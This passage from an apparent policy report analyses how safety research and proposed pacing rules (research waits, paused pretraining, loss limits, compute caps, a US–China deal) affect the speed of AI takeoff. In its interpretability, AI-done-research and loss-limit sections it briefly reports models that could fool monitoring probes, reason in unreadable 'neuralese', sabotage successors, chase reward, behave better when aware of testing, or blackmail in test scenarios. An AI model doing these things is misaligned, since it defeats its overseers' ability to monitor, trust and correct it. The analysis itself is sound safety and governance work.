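Anthropic's safety policy shows how difficult it can be to act on a number. According to Cotra, the policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than more chips or other inputs. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

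The measurements can't easily settle the question, because a threshold of two falls well inside METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic can see the unpublished evidence about the cause, but has a commercial interest in how it interprets the rule. If a future rule slowed development at such a threshold, a few months of argument over whether AI had reached it could use up much of a short takeoff.

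## Safety research that also improves AI systems

Customers and safety researchers both want AI that does what people ask of it. Some safety research therefore makes AI products more useful, which brings in money for further development. Some gives developers tools for understanding their models, and they can also use these tools to train better models. Other safety research, such as removing a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons, has almost no commercial use.

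The table applies the five sorting questions to one example of each. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give highly rated ones. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and some researchers now use signals from inside a model to guide its training.

| Question | RLHF, 2017–2020 | Training on signals from inside a model | Removing weapons knowledge |
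|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected or heavily funded? | Neglected at first, heavily funded later | Neglected until recently | Neglected |
| Would others have done it anyway? | Yes, but people dispute how soon | Probably, once it clearly improves training | Perhaps only under legal or public pressure |
| Stock or growth rate? | Uses up an easy improvement | Could raise the growth rate if it lets AI learn new kinds of research | Neither |
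| Does the effect grow with AI labour or chips? | Only through investment it attracted | Yes, if it helps to train AI researchers | No |
| Only after the start threshold? | No | No | No |
| Likely result | Slightly earlier arrival, little change in takeoff | Little change so far, possibly faster takeoff | No direct change in either |

### RLHF and the arrival of chatbots

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI. When he began, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human ratings, so they took little interest in harder problems, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an answer is good. He wanted to get this simple method working so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods on top of it.

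Critics said that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous AI. Christiano replied that RLHF made little difference to profits at the time, because developers could get nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers. He also expected safety research to speed up AI only slightly, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent from 2017 to 2020, and had brought powerful AI a few days closer. These guesses are consistent, since 0.2–0.5% of four years is three to seven days.

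ChatGPT had come out two months before Christiano's post, and Habryka thought it proved Christiano wrong. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's impact to the chat format, the ease of access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. He thought people would have found that out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

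The two disagreed less once they compared figures. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2–5%. Christiano estimated that advanced AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does.

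These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka and Christiano disagreed much more about the effect of RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead, so he would attribute very little of his one to four weeks to RLHF.

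The evidence on RLHF's contribution was mixed. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on examples and highly rated answers, and a later version with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. One commenter found ChatGPT far better at conversation than the earlier version, but OpenAI may have changed other things besides the training method.

Habryka also pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. He thought it behaved too badly to be a viable product. One commenter blamed poor training rather than the lack of RLHF, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Another suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones. If so, RLHF could matter commercially even if average quality hardly changed, because a company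 may hold back a product that embarrasses it.

They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano said John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and that the only other leading laboratory with RLHF, Anthropic, employed many of the same people. He wanted to see the method appear at a company with no such connection.

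Later events support Christiano's view that developers would eventually have wanted RLHF. The research institute Ai2 now describes preference training, the family of methods that includes RLHF, as a key step in developing language models. But this doesn't show how soon developers would have adopted RLHF without the early safety work.

Either way, the effect on takeoff is probably small. As with language model agents, most of the days gained will have been lost again before the start threshold, unless ChatGPT led companies to build chip factories or data centres that they would otherwise still lack when takeoff begins.

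Christiano also came to see a weakness in his own case, because more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. The early work may have helped safety less than he hoped, even if it sped up AI's arrival only slightly.

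### When safety scores rise with capability

Some safety problems shrink as models get better, and work on those problems is easy to mistake for lasting progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such problems by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

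Researchers tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined the results into the single score that best captured the differences between models, accounting for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

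| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting human-written prompts that try to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

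For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They advised researchers to report how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve on its own.

This helps with the counterfactual test. If larger models would soon have avoided common misconceptions anyway, a method that makes models avoid them earlier adds little lasting safety. But a high correlation doesn't show that the method makes models more capable or brings either threshold closer, since a company could train a model to avoid a list of misconceptions without improving anything else. A low correlation also doesn't show that a method has no effect on pace, because customers may still pay for it.

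Later studies suggest that the relation between safety scores and general capability depends on the test and the models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they scored them on the safe records alone. On a different test, more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, though the difference could be chance.

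*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safe behaviour. It measured capability with a ranking based on users' votes for the answers they preferred. Ren and colleagues had counted that ranking as a measure of alignment. It can be used for either because people prefer answers that are both competent and well behaved.

Safety may also not be a single property that greater capability can improve. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability usually rank models similarly. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or bias often rank models differently from others of the same kind. A developer can therefore improve one safety score without improving another, and neither score is much evidence of a project's effect on the pace of AI.

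### Interpretability as a training tool

Interpretability could have a larger effect on takeoff than RLHF did, because developers have only begun to use it for training. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to directly solving problems that matter for making AGI go well. More practical tools are also more likely to help developers improve their products.

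*Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the clearest example so far. It describes an attempt to stop a language model from stating false facts. The researchers had a larger model check factual claims by searching the web, and used its verdicts to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes learned to recognise false claims and judge corrections, and the researchers used the probes' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

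The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, and the model did no worse on standard benchmarks. Judging a correction cost about 90 times less than having the larger model check it. Most of the improvement came from correcting answers as the model wrote them. About 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction.

The probe-based reward matters more for takeoff speed than the improvement in factual accuracy, because AI is still weakest at research that is hard to check. If probes could detect both false claims and good judgement, developers could train AI to do research that would otherwise slow the rest of AI research, which would make takeoff faster. But the probes in this experiment learned from a model that could look up the truth, which isn't possible when judging whether a new research direction will succeed.

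Others are using interpretability to choose or repair training data. *From Insight to Action* (2026) describes a way to select data using features found inside the model. Goodfire worked with Ai2's openly published training data and code. According to Ai2, Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the wider gains in capability. Goodfire hopes eventually to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and to change what it learns during training.

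None of this shows that interpretability has sped up the training of a frontier model. Goodfire's experiment on false claims used a model with 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, two of the company's leaders called the techniques immature and said developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

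One risk is that a model learns to fool the probes instead of behaving better, which would also make the probes useless for monitoring. Goodfire tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes still worked on the trained model afterwards, which is encouraging, but a more capable model under stronger pressure might learn to fool them.

Large developers are interested all the same. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. So OpenAI seems to have wanted Goodfire's tools at least partly for safety, but a developer that has such tools can also use them to improve its models.

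### Safety research done by AI

During takeoff, AI can do safety research as well as capability research. In Gan's model, the stock of safety knowledge grows each month by

yield × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*q* / 0.05)),

where *q* is the share of a laboratory's compute that goes to safety research. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from running its models. At the usual share of 5%, the bracket equals 1. Gan sets the yield at 0.086, which means that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

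Suppose the laboratory raises the share to 25% and takes the extra compute from its customers. A month of research then removes 13% of later hazard. Capability research keeps all its compute, so AI reaches both thresholds on the original dates. Over Gan's 18-month takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 46%.

The yield could also rise as models become better researchers. If it tripled by the end of takeoff, a month of research then would remove 23% of later hazard, even at the usual 5% share. All these figures depend on the initial yield, which is a judgment-based estimate.

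The model leaves out any help that safety research gives to capability research, but this is easy to add. If a tenth of the extra safety compute also did the work of capability research, takeoff would be about a week shorter, or a month shorter if half of it did. Even losing a month looks small compared with the reduction in risk, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have produced better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts have. But in METR's November tests, models did badly at designing evaluations, which is also safety research. AI may therefore help safety research most on problems with a clear measure of success, which is also where it helps capability research most.

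Safety and capabilities research need many of the same skills, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to test. A company that trains AI to do these things for safety research can immediately use it for capabilities research too. Training AI in these skills therefore speeds up AI development, but using an existing AI for safety research doesn't necessarily do so. If the company takes the chips for that safety research from capabilities research rather than from serving customers, takeoff becomes longer.

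People also have to be able to trust the results. Chan and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. They warn that a misaligned AI could sabotage the development of its successors. If people have to check every important result themselves, safety research will speed up much less than you would expect from the number of AI researchers, and capability research, which is often easier to check, could advance faster.

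### Whether safety work makes developers go faster

A safety method that has no technical effect on capability can still change the pace of AI development, because a company that believes its models are safer may release them sooner or spend less time studying each one before training the next.

Gan's model shows how large this effect could be if a laboratory slows down only when the monthly hazard would otherwise exceed a fixed ceiling. Staying below the ceiling takes 12 months of delay if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Doubling productivity from half the assumed level would therefore shorten takeoff by about 13 months.

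That is still not a reason to avoid safety research. The ceiling permits the same hazard each month, so it permits less in total over a shorter takeoff. If the laboratory instead follows a fixed schedule, better safety research doesn't change the dates, and all of its benefit is lower risk.

Real companies probably fall somewhere in between. At Gan's usual rate, ordinary safety research takes about eight months to halve hazard. By that measure, a method that halves hazard would do harm only if a company responded by giving up more than eight months of that research.

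The danger is greater when a method makes AI look safer than it is. Some critics of RLHF feared it would do this, because it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad to people, and some bad behaviour looks fine. Developers might then have a false sense of security and neglect deeper problems. Christiano replied that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He compared withholding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against taxation.

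Sydney partly supports his reply. If Microsoft trained it without RLHF, the lack of a good safety method didn't stop the company from releasing a chatbot that behaved badly. But if Habryka was right that such a product could not have lasted, RLHF helped companies keep chatbots on the market.

Misleading benchmarks could have the same effect as misleading methods. Ren and colleagues argue that companies under public or regulatory pressure present capability gains as safety progress. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a bias test as a safety measure although scores on the test had a 77% correlation with capability. A regulator who relaxed a limit because of such a score would let AI develop faster without a matching fall in risk.

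These cases show that safety work can influence what companies release and what they tell the public, but they don't show by how many days it moves either threshold. Companies' records of release decisions would be better evidence if they showed how long safety work delayed each model's release and whether a new safety method shortened the delay.

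## Rules that slow AI development: which input each one holds back

In 2026, companies and researchers proposed several rules for pacing, which means deliberately keeping AI progress slower than developers could make it. A rule can restrict the research that AI systems do, the pretraining of new models, the use of better software, or the supply of chips. The inputs it doesn't restrict keep growing, and developers can use what has accumulated once the rule ends.

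| Rule | Input held back | Date it moves | What keeps growing | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model may do AI research | AI labour | End date more than arrival | Chips, methods and the abilities of the waiting model | The company puts a better model to work at once |
| Delay to one pretraining run | Pretraining | Either date by a few days at most | Chips and methods | The run starts with better methods |
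| Limit on pretraining loss | Pretraining | Possibly neither by much | Post-training, chips and unused methods | Developers use the saved methods in new runs |
| Cap on research compute from the start threshold | Chips for research | End date only | The total number of chips | Companies switch chips back to research |
| Plan A, a deal between the United States and China | Software | End date, by years | Chips, and published methods that nobody may use | Takeoff resumes many times faster |
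| Freeze on new chips and factories | Chips | End date more than arrival, if it starts late | Methods | Supply recovers slowly |

### Waiting before a new model does research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would limit how fast AI can improve AI. Developers already use models for small parts of this work, such as writing code to filter training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors and no person understands the process. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait.

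Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. This kind of rule covers models the public never sees, which matters because companies do their research with their best internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

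In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much time such waits would gain. The last column follows from the other two.

| Length of the wait | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI | Change in the time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 2 weeks longer |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 1.5–3 months longer |

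If takeoff starts at the Superhuman AI Researcher, a wait both delays arrival and slows takeoff. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which is generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

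Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude far too short. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that all progress halts during each wait. The waits would then give people 6 × 14 = 84 more days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

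Even 84 days is too high, because a company keeps working with its previous model during the wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, 14 days of work with the old model would take 9.3 days with the new one. The company would therefore lose 4.7 days per wait, or 28 days over six waits. It would lose the full 84 only if it stopped all research during every wait.

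Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that people can build it safely. Lifland recommends a wait of more than 90 days, but sees some value in Anthropic practising with a short one.

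### Delaying a pretraining run

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

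Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the model probably understates the delay slightly. Anthropic would make up the other 39 or 40 of the 42 days because its researchers keep finding better methods while the run waits, and can use them when it begins. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which holds back human research labour as well.

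### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general restriction on pretraining. Developers would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they reach a stated safety milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes one possible milestone, a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

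Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. According to 机器之心, the company's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI will reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 about four months later. A limit set just above that range would therefore take effect early in 2027.

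Loss has practical advantages as a basis for a rule. It summarises many abilities in one number, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which might warn them of abilities nobody has thought to test. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase wasn't sure loss was the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

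Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token. A single limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to the limit than it is. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test.

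Kaplan of Anthropic replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
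| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates roughly the minimum capability it must have, but not how much more capable it might be. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable.

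Kaplan's second drawback is that a company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost. For example, it could change how quickly the model learns at the end of pretraining, or train it partly for something other than predicting the next token. Customers wouldn't notice as long as the finished model worked equally well. To look weaker on a test of finished models, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

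Third, a limit on pretraining could lead companies to use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to chase reward in unintended ways. An automated audit of four recent Claude models found less misbehaviour in those with stronger base models. On a scale where lower is better, scores ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

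On the other side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve too. The first drawback he lists is much better supported than the third, because it rests on measured scores for seven models, while the third depends on how companies would respond to an untried limit.

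Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. These measures cover more of what matters for takeoff than loss alone, but the measure of research speedup is still very imprecise, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows.

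Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would help, but less than other ways of pacing. They agree that companies could game it. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to some of the correct text. Auditors would easily catch that, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens was a trick or an ordinary design choice.

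Larsen and colleagues worry more about the methods that researchers would keep discovering during the limit. Rivals could steal these methods, and a company that broke the rule could use them all at once and return almost to its old path. For this reason, they would also restrict research on pretraining methods. Post-training would continue, and they think it may be enough to turn existing models into a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the limit might hardly change the arrival date. They expect such a system to be able to build even more capable AI despite the limit, so the end date might not move much either. They still favour the proposal because it would create a common standard that developers could later extend.

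### Limits on compute

A rule about chips can limit the size of a single training run or the total amount of research. A limit on single runs would now do little. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, the threshold laws in California and New York use to define a frontier model. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold, because methods have improved so much. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data.

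The AI Futures Project prefers to limit research compute directly. Once AI reached the Automated Coder milestone, its illustrative rule would reserve 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for capability research, compared with 50% in Gan's full-speed scenario. The rule wouldn't change the arrival date, but by Gan's equation it would make progress 3.2 times slower at any given capability and lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 33.

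Most of that benefit depends on keeping the rule in place. If a government lifted it after a year, companies could immediately give ten times as much compute to capability research, and their total stock of chips would have quadrupled by then. Takeoff would then end after about 22 months, so the year under the rule would have lengthened it by less than four months.

### Plan A: pausing software while chips accumulate

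The AI Futures Project thinks that rules in one country can't gain enough time. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Under its plan, if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

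Plan A is the group's scenario for a successful agreement. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each country declares its chips, inspectors count them, and developers train models only in data centres that inspectors have checked.

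According to Forethought, the deal pauses software progress earlier than that, from about 2030, just before AI could start improving its own software very quickly. Capability still rises because the number of chips grows. Researchers may look for new methods but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

Plan A stretches takeoff, as defined here, over five to ten years, depending on whether AI at the level of top experts counts as reaching the end threshold. The plan would have to start sooner than it does in the scenario, because the AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, two years before the scenario's agreement.

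Davidson's main criticism, published by Forethought, is that the accumulated chips would make takeoff much faster if the deal broke down. The plan increases the world's compute about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how compute speeds up takeoff, a breakdown in 2033 would make takeoff 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal. A breakdown in 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, so a takeoff that would have taken a year could be over in a day. With Gan's lower exponent, it would still take only about four days. Neither calculation includes the possibility that developers would also start using all the banned methods at once.

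How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little if a broken deal makes it faster. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could cause the explosion the plan is meant to prevent. They also increase the number of companies and countries that could start one, and each might be tempted to cheat first for fear that another would.

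The plan is meant to remove this danger by putting each country's computers within the other's reach. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would stop without regular encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If one country cheated, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

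Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting the violation might take days, and by then a very fast takeoff could be over, or the cheating country could have copied its models elsewhere. He worries most that the other country would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage the honest side from destroying the cheater's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy.

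### Holding back chips first

Davidson suggests the opposite arrangement, in which countries ban new chips and chip factories but let software improve slowly. If the agreement failed, far fewer chips would be available to speed up takeoff. The earlier test of the AI Futures Model gives this some support, since stopping compute growth in 2029 lengthened takeoff much more than it delayed arrival.

Davidson grants that making AI more capable by increasing compute is probably safer than doing so by improving software. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, while those with few chips may have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. He considers this a big advantage for Plan A, though he thinks people will have to learn to align neuralese models eventually. Plan A would at least let them do so with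 the help of more capable AI that they could already trust.

Software also leaks more easily than hardware, because a secret project can copy a method but not a data centre. Better security would help, as would choosing methods that work only with large amounts of compute, or designing software to run badly on chips outside approved data centres.

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start by holding back chips because that choice is easier to reverse. If neuralese proved too dangerous, countries could build more chips and improve AI that way, although it would take a while. If Plan A's enforcement proved unreliable, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that had become enormously valuable. This is a good argument for delaying the chip build-up, as long as secret projects can't use leaked software to overtake the legitimate ones in the meantime.

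### How long an agreement could last

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how accumulating chips can weaken an agreement before anyone breaks it. In Gan's model, two countries pause capability research and continue safety research. Both benefit from the lower risk, but each could gain more by secretly continuing capability research. Monitoring can deter cheating only if the other country discovers it early enough to respond. The time available for this is the response window.

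The weaker country is the rival described earlier, which starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, or less if it begins later with more compute. At first it gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source runs out as the gap closes. Faster catch-up shortens the response window, which requires more monitoring. When the window falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9, monitoring costs as much as the countries gain from cooperating, so the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

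| Version of the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matching, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Even when cooperation is possible, the countries might race, because each has reason to race if it expects the other to. The dates are illustrative because Gan assumes each country's gains and losses. Gan also assumes the leader would need a fixed 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If more compute shortened that time too, the agreement would fail sooner.

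In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months and has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. Plan A would let compute grow only 1.3- to 2-fold a year between 2035 and 2040, so ninefold growth would take roughly three to nine years. By that measure, the agreement might last for most or all of Plan A's intended five-year pause.

Other features of Plan A would shorten the response window from the beginning. By 2035, the world would have about 1,000 times as much compute as in 2030. China would also be closer to the United States, because both would have access to published methods and China would have a larger share of the world's chips. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than the 6.9 months needed, so the agreement couldn't start if costs were the same.

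Gan's model gives Davidson's proposal some support. If neither country added chips during a pause, the weaker one would still need 12 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. But the countries in the model also stop improving their software. Under Davidson's proposal, software would keep advancing, and a secret project could use any improvements that leaked.

### When a rival keeps going

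Without an agreement, a rule that makes one country's takeoff safer can increase the risk for the world. In a scenario where the weaker country continues at full speed, Gan finds this for both a ceiling on monthly risk and a wait before new models do research, like the one Amodei proposes. Each rule lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that somebody does.

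The reason is that both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. Hazard averages about 0.02 a month before those months and 0.35 a month during them, so a ceiling between those levels would have most of its effect in the last three months. This is when the rival can catch up with the leader and have very capable systems of its own, and Gan assumes that the rival's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. Rules that reserve compute for other uses avoid some of this problem because they spread the delay more evenly over takeoff.

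A ceiling could also delay the leader for years, up to 52 months in the example from Gan's October paper described earlier. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 60–90-day wait, which Lifland expects to delay TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months, would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. A 52-month delay would be more than four times as long as even a 12-month lead.

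The leader can instead gain some time by slowing its rival. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement with it, and fewer chips would slow China's own research. Better security at American companies would reduce the spread of their ideas and models. In Gan's example, that spread is at first the rival's main source of progress. Anthropic's postponed training run may therefore matter more because of the security work done in those six weeks than because it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days.
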